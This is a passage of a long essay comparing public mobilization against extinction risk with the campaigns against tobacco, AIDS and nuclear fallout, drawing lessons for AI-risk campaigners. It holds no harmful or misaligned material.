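In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still prioritize extinction risk when it competes with other issues. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The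 gap between concern and salience therefore appears here too.

Americans in the first sample gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction this century, and a median of 30 percent for how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Chinese respondents in a parallel survey gave medians of 15 and 40 percent.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change Americans' priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 people, half were initially asked how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it deserved the highest priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median chance they required for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other half. Yet they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as health care and education than the other half did.

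In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson did not change their priorities either, but it did make them think extinction was less likely. Their median estimate was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had no lesson.

### Numbing or disbelief?

Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she worries about extinction, then does nothing about it. She may believe in the danger but be numb to its scale, so that 8 billion deaths affect her little more than 8 million would. Or she may not really believe extinction will happen.

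Disbelief seems a better explanation than numbing for weak mobilization. Extinction would kill the woman's own children, so if she truly believed there was a 5 percent chance of it, she would have a strong motive to act even if she felt nothing for the other 8 billion people. Darfur suggests that numbing can be enough by itself to prevent action, because governments knew the killings were under way. But the people who ignored Darfur were in no danger themselves, and nearly all the experiments on numbing measured concern for strangers.

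The survey estimates appear to contradict this, since an estimate of 5 percent is not disbelief. But people do not seem to hold these estimates firmly, since the answers of those who took a short lesson can be less than half as high as everyone else's. Coleman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 percent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Someone who has never considered the question may say 5 percent because it sounds small, and not change any plans as a result.

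Some people may not have heard of the danger, rather than being numb to it or disbelieving it. The survey reported in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is true of many Americans, though it had only 300 participants and used a method described in the post as rough. Others may feel powerless. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' research rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.78 out of 7, but ordinary citizens' ability at only 3.04.

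An experiment could separate numbing from disbelief by varying the death toll and the probability independently. Participants would read credible evidence that an AI disaster has either a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of happening. Half of each group would read that it would kill 8 million people, and the other half that it would kill 8 billion. Everyone could then write to a legislator. If the higher probability produced many more letters, that would point to disbelief as the main obstacle. If only the probability made a difference, people would be numb to scale as well, but campaigners could still win support by persuading them that the danger is real.

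The experiment would work only if participants believed what they read. Researchers can't test this belief by offering bets on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. They could offer bets on earlier signs of danger, such as whether an AI system will cause a smaller disaster by a certain date. They could also follow the same people for several years and see whether those who come to think a catastrophe more likely start going to meetings.

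## Tobacco: patients, bystanders and a blamed industry

The campaign against smoking seems to have had what AI campaigners lack. Cigarettes killed huge numbers of people, doctors could name the disease, and a few large companies made the product. But in the United States, patients led very little of the campaign. Scientists found the harm by comparing groups of strangers, news stories often blamed smokers for getting sick, and people who disliked other people's smoke did much of the organizing.

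### The first victims were statistics

In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a case-control study of 684 confirmed cases of lung cancer. In a case-control study, researchers compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. If smoking is much more common among the sick, it may be a cause. In 1954, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society reported on a study of 187,766 men in which they first recorded who smoked and then counted who died.

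Studies like these need many sick people, but they do not identify individual victims. Some people who never smoke also get lung cancer, so a doctor could not be certain that a particular smoker would have stayed healthy without cigarettes. Researchers could only show that smoking raised the number of deaths.

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee had gathered no new data. *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson, 1999) argues that its report mattered because it put the federal government's authority behind existing evidence. The share of Americans who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 70 percent in 1970.

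But belief did not produce a grassroots movement against smoking in 1964, and the American Medical Association refused to endorse the committee's report. In 1965 Congress put a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. The same law required the Surgeon General to report on smoking every year, and those reports later gave campaigners a steady supply of news.

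Smokers with lung cancer were hard to build a campaign around because they had chosen to smoke. In 1957 the American Cancer Society wrote that smoking "must be left to the judgment of individuals." An official who joined its national office in 1960 later recalled that the society had decided to condemn cigarettes but never the companies that made them. Its branches in tobacco-growing states had warned that they would be unable to raise money.

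Nathanson cites a study of news stories from 1960 and 1984, which found that tobacco coverage disproportionately blamed the victims and left prevention up to them. Stories about drinking also tended to blame the victims, but most called for government action. These findings fit the pooled donation experiments, in which naming a victim worked more reliably when the victim bore little responsibility for being in need.

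### Nonsmokers organize

Clara Gouin's father died of lung cancer at 57, and she blamed cigarettes. Her friends complained only that other people's smoke got into their hair and clothes. In early 1971 she invited some of them to her living room in Maryland and founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP. A local lung association provided space, a mimeograph machine and a mailing list. By 1974 GASP's newsletter listed 56 American chapters, although Gouin's budget never exceeded $10,000 a year.

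GASP called nonsmokers "involuntary victims of tobacco smoke" and claimed that their right to clean air outweighed a smoker's right to a harmful habit. Until then, most people had thought smokers endangered only themselves, so the government could do little except advise them to stop. If smokers were harming others, the government could restrict smoking even in a country that disliked official interference in private habits.

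Patients still had some influence, mostly through their families. Three of the seven early activists in Nathanson's interviews had lost close relatives to illnesses they blamed on smoking. But a much larger group of potential supporters simply found smoke irritating. GASP had to persuade them that this was a legitimate complaint and that others shared it. Like the unemployed viewers in Iyengar and Kinder's experiments, they may have seen their problem as only a private misfortune, but GASP offered them a group to join.

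The organizing also came before most of the science. The Surgeon General first mentioned a possible danger to nonsmokers in 1972 and did not devote a whole report to it until 1986. Yet Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and the share of Americans who considered smoking hazardous to nonsmokers rose from 46 percent in 1974 to 81 percent in 1987.

Nathanson gives two reasons why campaigners could manage without firm evidence. People need little proof to reject a risk that somebody else imposes on them. A 1969 article in *Science* estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. People also already knew that smoke killed smokers, so it was easy to believe that it could hurt the person at the next table. AI campaigners can use only the first reason, since nobody outside the companies has agreed to the risk. The second depended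 on deaths that had already happened.

In 1978 a polling firm told the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco companies' lobbying group, that the nonsmokers' movement was the greatest single threat to the industry. Activists in California narrowly lost statewide votes that year and in 1980, then turned to city and county governments, where the companies had less influence. By 1993 more than 500 American communities regulated smoking in some form. It is hard to know how much of this the activists caused. Nathanson acknowledges that politicians may have encouraged the activism, or that growing public interest in health may have produced both it and the laws.

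### Gun control had more visible victims

Nathanson compares the campaign against smoking with the campaign for gun control, which began at about the same time and also faced a rich, well-connected opponent. Gun control had highly visible victims but was less successful, which suggests that visible victims were not the main reason for success. President Kennedy was assassinated less than two months before the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Almost all the gun-control leaders she interviewed had direct experience of gun violence, and the founder of one of the main groups had lost a son to a handgun.

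In 1980 and 1981, gunmen killed John Lennon and wounded President Reagan and the Pope. One activist recalled that his group grew rapidly, but then interest died. The *New York Times* ran 42 articles on gun control in 1980 and 62 in 1981, but no more than 39 in any year from 1982 to 1988. The first federal gun law after those shootings, passed in 1986, loosened restrictions, and Congress did not pass a significant new control until 1993.

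Nathanson offers several explanations for the difference:

- **Disputed danger.** Scientists largely agreed about cigarettes, while scholars disagreed about guns. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 42 percent of Americans said a gun made a home safer.
- **Organized opponents.** The National Rifle Association had a large and loyal membership that claimed a constitutional right. Smokers' rights groups were little more than a front for the tobacco companies.
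- **Weak local groups.** Gun control had no equivalent of GASP's chapters, and its national organizations often fought each other.
- **Victims who did not join.** Half of homicide victims belonged to minority groups, and many were young Black men in inner cities. The gun-control movement was mostly white and middle class, and recruited few people from the communities that suffered most.

Comparing two movements cannot show which of these mattered most. Nathanson also judged each movement by its own goals, a standard she admits favored the antismoking side because its members agreed on what they wanted. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that a shocking death is not enough to sustain a movement. Each shooting brought gun-control groups new attention, but they had few local chapters to keep people involved after it faded.

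### Bystanders with names

Secondhand smoke eventually gave campaigners victims whom nobody could blame. Flight attendants were especially sympathetic victims because they could not leave the cabin. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Up in Smoke*, a handful of them lobbied Congress in the 1980s to end smoking on planes. In 1991, nonsmoking flight attendants sued the industry in *Broin v. Philip Morris*, alleging that the companies had known about the danger and hidden it. The lead plaintiff, Norma Broin, had lung cancer. Wilson's *Big Tobacco Settles With Nonsmokers* reported that 60,000 flight attendants sought $5 billion in damages.

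Their suit was the first class action against American tobacco companies to reach trial. Loney reported in *Flight attendant takes stand in landmark Fla tobacco trial* (1997) that when Broin testified, the court let her say little about her cancer or her work on smoky planes. The companies settled after four months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Upholds Flight Attendants' Tobacco Deal*, they agreed to pay $300 million for a research foundation and $49 million for the plaintiffs' legal fees and costs, but nothing to the flight attendants.

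Individual flight attendants could still sue, though not for punitive damages. *Suit Threatens Smoking Accord* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen challenged the settlement as unfair to them. The foundation, FAMRI, maintains in its *History* that the companies would not agree to pay individuals. Most of the money went to research, although sick plaintiffs had made the case possible.

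Heather Crowe, a Canadian waitress, did much more of her campaigning in person. She had never smoked, but had spent 40 years serving customers who did. In 2002, when she was 57, doctors told her she had terminal lung cancer. Ontario's workers' compensation board accepted that her job had caused it and awarded her C$40,000. It was the province's third such award, after those to a prison guard and a person who worked in a confined space, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario woman diagnosed with terminal lung cancer never smoked a day*.

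The federal health department featured Crowe in a television commercial and a brochure, *2ND HAND SMOKE IN THE WORKPLACE IS A REAL THREAT* (Health Canada, 2002). She also set out on a speaking tour of every province and territory with Physicians for a Smoke-Free Canada (Nunatsiaq News, *Second-hand smoke kills, Ottawa woman says*). She said she bore no ill will toward the food-service industry, but she wanted a law against smoking in workplaces.

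Crowe died in May 2006, days before smoke-free laws were due to take effect in Ontario and Quebec. In a press release from the Clean Air Coalition of BC, the head of a heart charity said that people in both provinces could thank her. Praise from allies is weak evidence of her influence, because health groups were pressing for the same laws.

Broin and Crowe both had lung cancer, but most deaths from secondhand smoke are from heart disease. *Recent trends in exposure to secondhand smoke in the United States population* cites estimates of 35,000 deaths from heart disease and 3,000 from lung cancer. Heart disease is also common among people who avoid smoke, so nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without exposure. Lung cancer in a nonsmoker is rarer and easier to connect with a smoky workplace. Campaigners therefore had a few convincing victims to represent a much larger number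 known only from statistical estimates.

Some campaigners also exaggerated. Siegel (2007), in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, concluded that many antismoking groups wrongly claimed that a single brief exposure could kill a healthy nonsmoker. He did not dispute that long-term exposure causes heart disease.

### What the companies knew

For decades, tobacco companies denied that cigarettes caused disease or addiction. In 1994, investigators uncovered company documents, some from the early 1950s, that acknowledged both. The documents were important because they showed what executives had known while they reassured the public, though scientists learned little about cigarettes from them. In Stone's scheme, this evidence made the companies an intentional cause of harm rather than an inadvertent one, and people get angry much more easily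 about intentional harm.

The documents helped in court as well. The companies had long argued that smokers accepted the risks. That defense is weaker if the seller was hiding the risks, and weaker still if the product is addictive and most customers started as teenagers. (Climate campaigners have since used fossil-fuel companies' documents in a similar way.)

Even so, attacks on the industry had started before 1994. In 1988 an American Cancer Society official called tobacco companies "merchants of death" on national television, something the society would not have allowed in the 1960s. By the 1990s fewer people smoked, and those who did tended to be younger and poorer. Nathanson thought this made the industry easier to attack, but she doubted that attacking it would reduce smoking. In her view, smoking had fallen because nonsmokers made it socially unacceptable.

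### Body bags outside Philip Morris

A national advertising campaign soon tested her doubt. A 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states created the American Legacy Foundation. In 2000 the foundation launched "truth," a campaign for teenagers that drew on an earlier one in Florida. Its ads attacked the industry's marketing and its efforts to hide the effects of smoking.

In the best-known ad, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters, one for each person tobacco killed in a day. Melillo's *Foundation Ads Bag Big Tobacco* described another ad, in which teenagers fed the company's documents into a giant shredder.

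The body bags made a statistic visible without identifying any of the dead. Tobacco killed 1,200 Americans a day, and that many bags would fit on a sidewalk, while the yearly total of about 438,000 would be too many to stack there or take in at a glance. Daily figures also reduced psychic numbing in the study of wars described earlier. Because the bags lay outside the company's building, viewers saw the deaths and the company together.

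Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) estimated the campaign's effect in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, using a national survey of about 50,000 students a year from 1997 to 2002. Some television markets received many more of the ads than others, so the researchers could test whether smoking fell further where students had more chances to see them. They adjusted for family background, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

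Smoking among students fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues calculated that without the "truth" campaign it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent, so they credited the campaign with about 22 percent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The campaign did not assign its ads to markets at random, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews such programs, advises caution because school programs or local laws could have affected the results.

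A later study followed the same young people over time, which is a better way to test whether ads stop them from starting to smoke. In *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) used interviews with 8,904 adolescents from 1997 to 2004. They found that greater exposure to the campaign was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting, and estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 people from trying cigarettes. The benefit may not last, since *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* found no evidence that students exposed to more of the ads in their last year of high school were less likely to start smoking by age 19 or 20.

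These results count against Nathanson's doubt but don't settle it. The ads combined blame with facts about death and addiction, and the evaluations measured the whole campaign, so they can't show how much the body bags or the attacks on Philip Morris contributed. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a review of earlier research, offers some evidence that blaming the industry works. Young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry were more likely to believe that cigarette companies lie, and people with such beliefs tended to be further from becoming regular smokers. This is only a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since smokers may prefer not to think badly of the companies whose products they buy.

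### Former smokers give advice

In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, launched *Tips From Former Smokers*, a campaign that showed real people living with the damage from smoking and told viewers where to get help. One ad featured Terrie Hall, who had lost her voice box to cancer and later died of the disease. She explained how she got ready in the morning by putting in her false teeth, putting on a wig and covering the hole in her throat.

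Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, estimated the campaign's effect from 2012 to 2018. They surveyed 9,653 smokers, many of them more than once, and compared places and periods that had more ads with those that had fewer. They counted an attempt to quit as stopping for at least a day in the hope of stopping for good. At the campaign's average intensity, the share of smokers who had tried to quit in the previous three months was 3.9 percentage points higher than it would have been with no ads. Over seven years, this came to about 16.4 million extra attempts.

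In the four years for which Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues had suitable data, an average of 7.2 percent of people who tried to quit were still not smoking six months later. The researchers assumed, based on other studies, that 15.3 percent of those people would relapse over the following year, and so estimated about 1 million lasting quits, with an uncertainty range of roughly 880,000 to 1.1 million.

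This margin does not cover every uncertainty. Smokers reported their own attempts to quit, the CDC was evaluating its own campaign, and as with "truth," nobody had assigned the ads at random. An earlier evaluation, *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation*, estimated 522,000 lasting quits from 2012 to 2015, close to the total of about 507,000 from the later study's yearly figures for the same period. But the two evaluations used similar methods, so they could share the same errors.

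No study compared Hall's story with the body bags on the same audience. "Tips" tried to persuade adults to quit, and "truth" tried to stop teenagers from starting, so their totals do not show whether named patients work better than anonymous deaths. Viewers of either campaign could also protect themselves by not smoking, but people cannot avoid an AI catastrophe by not using AI themselves. Neither result therefore shows that similar ads would make people write to a legislator.

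### What depended on illness

Wynder and Graham could study lung cancer only because people already had it, whereas AI researchers cannot count the deaths from a catastrophe that has not occurred. Broin needed an injury to sue, Crowe needed one to claim compensation, and "Tips" needed patients who would describe their illnesses. Someone could pile up body bags for an AI catastrophe, but the number would be a forecast, and passers-by could reasonably object that nobody had died.

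A company memo showing that AI executives privately feared a disaster while publicly ruling it out would be damaging even if the disaster never happened. But the tobacco documents caused so much anger because customers had already died from the harms the companies denied. AI campaigners may also find less to expose, since some AI executives have warned about catastrophe in public.

The nonsmokers' movement depended least on illness. Its members used the known deaths of smokers to argue that smoke was dangerous, and some were grieving. But most needed only an irritation they could already feel, a right they thought smokers were violating, and a local group with achievable demands. GASP's members asked for smoke-free meeting rooms before they asked for laws.

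## AIDS: people with the disease as campaigners

People with AIDS and their friends built their own movement, whereas smokers with lung cancer did little campaigning. AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune system. American doctors diagnosed the first cases in 1981, many of them in gay men. By late 1986 almost 20,000 people had died.

The best-known group in the movement was ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which began in New York in early 1987. Its members blockaded a federal agency and threw the ashes of their friends onto the White House lawn, but they also learned enough medicine to argue with government scientists.

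### Deaths without sympathy

Thousands of deaths did not make the public sympathetic. The sociologist Deborah Gould, who belonged to ACT UP's Chicago chapter, described the mood of 1986 in a 2009 interview with Kinsman, *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*. President Reagan had not given a single policy speech on AIDS, officials were considering quarantine, and the columnist William F. Buckley wanted people with HIV to be tattooed. People who made such proposals were worried about catching AIDS, so they saw the sick as a threat.

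Many Americans also thought patients had brought the disease on themselves, much as they blamed smokers for lung cancer. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) cites a 1987 letter from Senator Jesse Helms to the *New York Times*, headlined "Only Morality Will Effectively Prevent AIDS from Spreading."

Ryan White, an Indiana teenager, was harder to blame because he caught HIV from a blood product he took for hemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly. His school still barred him in 1985, when other families feared infection. But he came to attract wide sympathy, and after he died in 1990 Congress named an HIV care program for him. Sympathy seems to have depended less on how sick people were than on how they had caught the virus.

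In June 1983, about a dozen gay men with AIDS met at a health conference in Denver and wrote a statement, *The Denver Principles* (Advisory Committee of People with AIDS, 1983). They condemned the word "victims" because it "implies defeat," and asked others to call them "People With AIDS."

Portraying people as helpless victims can attract donations, but officials rarely ask helpless people for advice, and these men wanted influence over decisions about their own disease. ACT UP later made the same demand in detail in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which called for full voting seats on every body that made decisions in the federal AIDS program.

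### From grief to anger

For years, gay communities responded to AIDS by nursing the sick, lobbying and holding candlelit vigils. Gould thinks shame and a fear of further rejection kept them to respectable tactics. In her account, this changed in June 1986, when the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against homosexual sodomy in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The ruling made many gay people furious with the government, though the case had nothing to do with AIDS. Within three months, activists in San Francisco were holding sit-ins about AIDS and getting arrested.

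The effect of one ruling is hard to separate from that of the rising death toll. But the deaths and the official neglect had gone on for years without producing street protests, so something else probably helped start the protests.

Gould uses the term "emotion work" for deliberate efforts to change what people feel. ACT UP's members did this by repeatedly expressing anger together in chants and demonstrations. She argues that this made anger seem legitimate and produced more of it. Grieving people learned to see a friend's death as something the government had allowed to happen.

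AIDS activists needed someone to blame, because a virus is a poor target for anger. The New York activist Larry Kramer argued that neglect could amount to genocide even if nobody intended it. He called Reagan and several health officials "equal to Hitler" because of the results of their inaction. Other activists wore stickers of a bloody palm print, captioned with the accusation that the US government had blood on its hands. In Stone's scheme, the activists recast what looked like an accidental cause as something close to an intentional one.

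### A deadline set by illness

Most members of ACT UP's New York chapter did not have HIV, according to a survey of 413 members cited in *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of AIDS research. Most were well-educated white gay men, and more than half had demonstrated for other causes before. Many activists said they joined because a close friend had died. The chapter's sense of urgency therefore came partly from members who had seen friends die, as well as from those who were dying themselves.

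Drug testing was far too slow for anyone who was already sick. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, describes the three phases of trials that a drug normally went through:

- **Phase I** tested whether the drug was safe, usually in a small group, and took six months to a year.
- **Phase II** tested whether it worked, in several hundred patients, and took up to two years.
- **Phase III** tested its risks and benefits in thousands of patients, and took one to three years.

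The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a drug, then had 180 days to review the results. The whole process could take more than six years. An FDA official recalled in Hudson Valley Press' *The AIDS Crisis and FDA, 30 Years Later* that people with AIDS lived for 6 to 18 months after diagnosis. Someone diagnosed on the first day of a Phase I trial would probably have died before Phase II ended.

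To draw attention to this deadline, some activists held up watches with the alarms ringing when the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, spoke at a conference in Boston in July 1988.

### The protest at the FDA

ACT UP planned its first national action for October 11, 1988, at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Beforehand, members in New York wrote a 35-page handbook that explained how the agency approved drugs and what was wrong with the process. Their media committee then reduced it to a few demands that reporters could understand.

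The activists' main demand was access to drugs as soon as Phase I trials had shown them to be safe, provided there was some theoretical reason to think they worked. They also wanted researchers to stop running trials in which some patients unknowingly received a placebo. They wanted trials to let participants take other medicines that prevented deadly infections, and to admit women, people of color and drug users. They also wanted health insurance to cover experimental treatment.

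In 1988, between 1,000 and 1,500 people surrounded the FDA headquarters. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), they chanted "Fifty-two will die today." They took a daily death toll to the people they blamed, as antismoking campaigners later did when they piled up a day's worth of body bags. Police arrested about 175 protesters, and the *Washington Post* reported that an estimated 550 employees stayed away from work.

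Two weeks later, a small group of activists met with FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the New York chapter, told Epstein that the street protest had been theater and that everyone in the group knew it. For the meeting, they chose about five issues that those officials could act on, instead of presenting forty demands.

### Learning the science

A few activists had scientific training, such as Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist who taught new members. Most of the leaders had none. Mark Harrington was writing scripts for a film company when he joined. He stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it made sense to her. Epstein found that once activists could discuss the details of a trial, researchers felt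 bound to answer their arguments.

The most effective of these arguments was about the trials. Researchers feared that if patients could get an experimental drug elsewhere, nobody would join a trial and risk getting the placebo. Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco group called Project Inform, replied that restricting access was already ruining the trials. Desperate patients lied to get in, shared their pills to reduce the risk of getting only placebo, secretly took other drugs, and dropped out if they learned they were on placebo. He argued that if patients could get the drug another way, those who still joined would be more likely to follow the rules, and the data would be better.

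Delaney may have exaggerated the problem. In a trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, blood tests suggested that very few patients on placebo were secretly taking it. But those patients had no symptoms yet, so they had less reason to cheat than people who were close to death.

ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee proposed a solution called parallel track. While a drug was in Phase II, patients who could not join the trial and had no good alternative would receive it outside the trial. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, initially rejected the idea but endorsed it in June 1989. He said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get patients into trials.

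### How much the protest changed

Drug access did become easier after the protest, but some of the changes had begun earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1987 | The FDA announces a plan to let some terminally ill patients have unapproved drugs |
| April 1988 | ACT UP presents parallel track to government researchers |
| July 1988 | The FDA lets patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs |
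| October 11, 1988 | Activists surround the FDA's headquarters |
| Fall 1988 | The FDA announces rules that allow it to approve some drugs after Phase II |
| June 1989 | Fauci endorses parallel track |
| September 1989 | The government announces the early release of ddI, a new AIDS drug |
| October 1992 | Stavudine becomes the first drug released under the formal parallel track policy |

In an online exhibit, the FDA (2018) credits the protest with pushing it to issue rules for faster drug approval. Levi instead emphasizes the links between the fall 1988 rules and long-standing frustration among drug companies and patients, as well as a task force on deregulation led by Vice President George Bush. Conservatives had wanted a weaker FDA for years, and many drug companies stood to gain from one. ACT UP was therefore pushing in a direction that powerful people already favored.

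Activists have a stronger claim to credit for parallel track, which Levi says originated with them. But they had proposed it six months before the protest, and Fauci adopted it eight months after it, following many conversations with ACT UP and Delaney. Some people suspected that he also wanted the activists' personal attacks to stop, since Kramer had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print. According to the FDA document *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*, companies submitted only one drug, stavudine, under the formal policy, and about 12,000 patients received it that way.

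Grossman concludes that American drug regulation would look very different without the AIDS activists, but he is judging their years of work, not just the one-day protest in Rockville. The protest probably mattered most because it put pressure on officials. It showed them that the movement was large and national, and it gave them a reason to listen to people who had already prepared a proposal.

The changes were not necessarily wise. Doctors discovered some of ddI's toxic effects only in longer trials. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the protest complains that some newer patient groups seem to want to dismantle the FDA, whereas ACT UP wanted it to work faster.

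### Bringing out the dead

The AIDS Memorial Quilt was a gentler way to make grief public. Friends and relatives sewed a panel for each person they had lost, and volunteers joined the panels. Cleve Jones, a San Francisco activist, had the idea in 1985 at a memorial for the murdered politician Harvey Milk, according to the blog post *1988* (2012). Volunteers first spread the Quilt on the National Mall in Washington in 1987. Visitors could see how many people had died and also read each name, so the display combined a statistic with identified victims.

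Some members of ACT UP thought mourning was not enough. In the Ashes Action of 1992, they marched to the White House with the ashes of people who had died of AIDS and threw the ashes over the fence. *Moving Politics* (2010), Lambda Literary's review of Gould's book of that name, quotes Avram Finkelstein, who took part. Afterwards he went back to the AIDS Memorial Quilt to look for the panel of his dead lover, Don, and wanted to throw that over the fence too.

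Activists also held political funerals, in which they carried friends' bodies through the streets. *Moving Politics excerpt*, a set of notes on Gould's book, quotes her view that these funerals "acknowledged, evoked, endorsed and bolstered" anger among lesbians and gay men. Marching behind a coffin turned a funeral, usually an occasion for a family to mourn privately, into a public accusation that somebody had caused the death.

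Anger did not sustain the movement indefinitely. Gould's ACT UP chapter closed in January 1995, before effective drug combinations became widely available. She thinks despair contributed to the decline. People kept dying despite everything activists had won, and ACT UP members expected so much hope and anger of one another that they could not talk openly about feeling hopeless.

### What AI campaigners can and can't copy

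AI campaigners have no victim's coffin to carry to a company's headquarters, and they cannot learn from a diagnosis when an AI catastrophe will kill them. They also lack a form of leverage specific to medicine. Researchers had a practical reason to keep people with AIDS satisfied, because they needed them to volunteer for trials and follow the rules. AI companies need customers and skilled staff, but not the cooperation of people who fear a catastrophe.

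Harrington started with a list of words he did not understand, and AI campaigners can build expertise in the same way, by learning how companies test their systems and what the tests miss. But ACT UP's experts also had experience of the disease. Jim Eigo, who helped develop parallel track, said he had a friend's face in mind for every AIDS-related condition he could describe.

AI campaigners can also make a precise demand and divide the work as ACT UP did, with a simple message outside the building and a short list of achievable requests inside. But parallel track gave patients something that at least one drug company was willing to supply. A law that delays a new AI system would usually cost its developer money, so AI campaigners should expect more resistance from industry than ACT UP met.

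They can feel personally in danger too. The New York survey is encouraging because it shows that people can campaign hard against a disease they do not have. But the members surveyed had seen it kill people they knew, and many belonged to the group it was killing fastest. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has to get the same urgency from an argument. Campaigners who create that urgency may then face the despair Gould described, especially if they tell supporters that everyone will probably die.

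## Nuclear weapons: fallout in children and the fear of war

Opponents of nuclear weapons had much the same problem as AI campaigners. They wanted to prevent a war between the United States and the Soviet Union that could have killed hundreds of millions of people but never happened. But they had some advantages. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 had shown that atomic bombs worked. Governments also kept testing new bombs in the open air, and radioactive dust from the tests, called fallout, fell on people in peacetime.

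### Strontium in baby teeth

In 1954, ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles away. The men became ill, and one died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the number of American magazine articles about nuclear weapons surged that year. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, was showing up in wheat and milk.

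Strontium-90 is chemically similar to calcium, so it takes the same route into the body. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and their growing bones and teeth absorb it. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth. The crown of a tooth barely changes once it has formed, so it preserves a record of the child's diet, and partly of the mother's, from years earlier.

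That December, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other St. Louis residents, took up the idea. According to its booklet for the public, *Baby Tooth Survey*, women volunteers ran the collection and distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. They gathered 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. Children who sent a tooth received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The survey had collected about 300,000 teeth by the time it ended, around 1970.

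The survey's director, Louise Reiss, published the first results, based on 20,439 teeth, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* in 1961. The results showed that teeth were a reliable guide to the strontium-90 in children's bones. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* later traced the rise by year of birth. Incisors from St. Louis children born between 1952 and 1954 averaged about 0.45 picocuries (a tiny unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The average was 3.46 for children born in 1958 and peaked at 10.6 for those born in late 1963 and early 1964.

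Rosenthal also found that the level in a tooth was proportional to the level in milk when the tooth formed. The ratio was 0.63 for the incisors of bottle-fed children, so milk with 10 picocuries per gram of calcium would produce a tooth with about 6.3.

Popular accounts give very different figures for the overall increase. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports a thirty-fold rise since 1951. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, and Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* reports a hundred-fold rise from 1945 to 1965. Early levels were close to zero, so a slightly different starting year changes the ratio a great deal.

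None of these figures showed that any child was ill. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such doses were "unknown at present," and the survey never followed up the donors' health, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand*. Any children who would get cancer could only be estimated statistically, not identified. But the strontium was already in children's teeth, and parents could object to it whether or not they expected a nuclear war.

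### How fallout widened the opposition

Fallout could worry people who did not oppose nuclear weapons. A parent who wanted a large American arsenal could still object to radioactive milk, but would have had to give up a belief about national defense to accept a pacifist's case against the bomb. The Committee for Nuclear Information never took an official position on testing, although many members opposed it. Its official neutrality probably made it easier for schools and scout troops to help.

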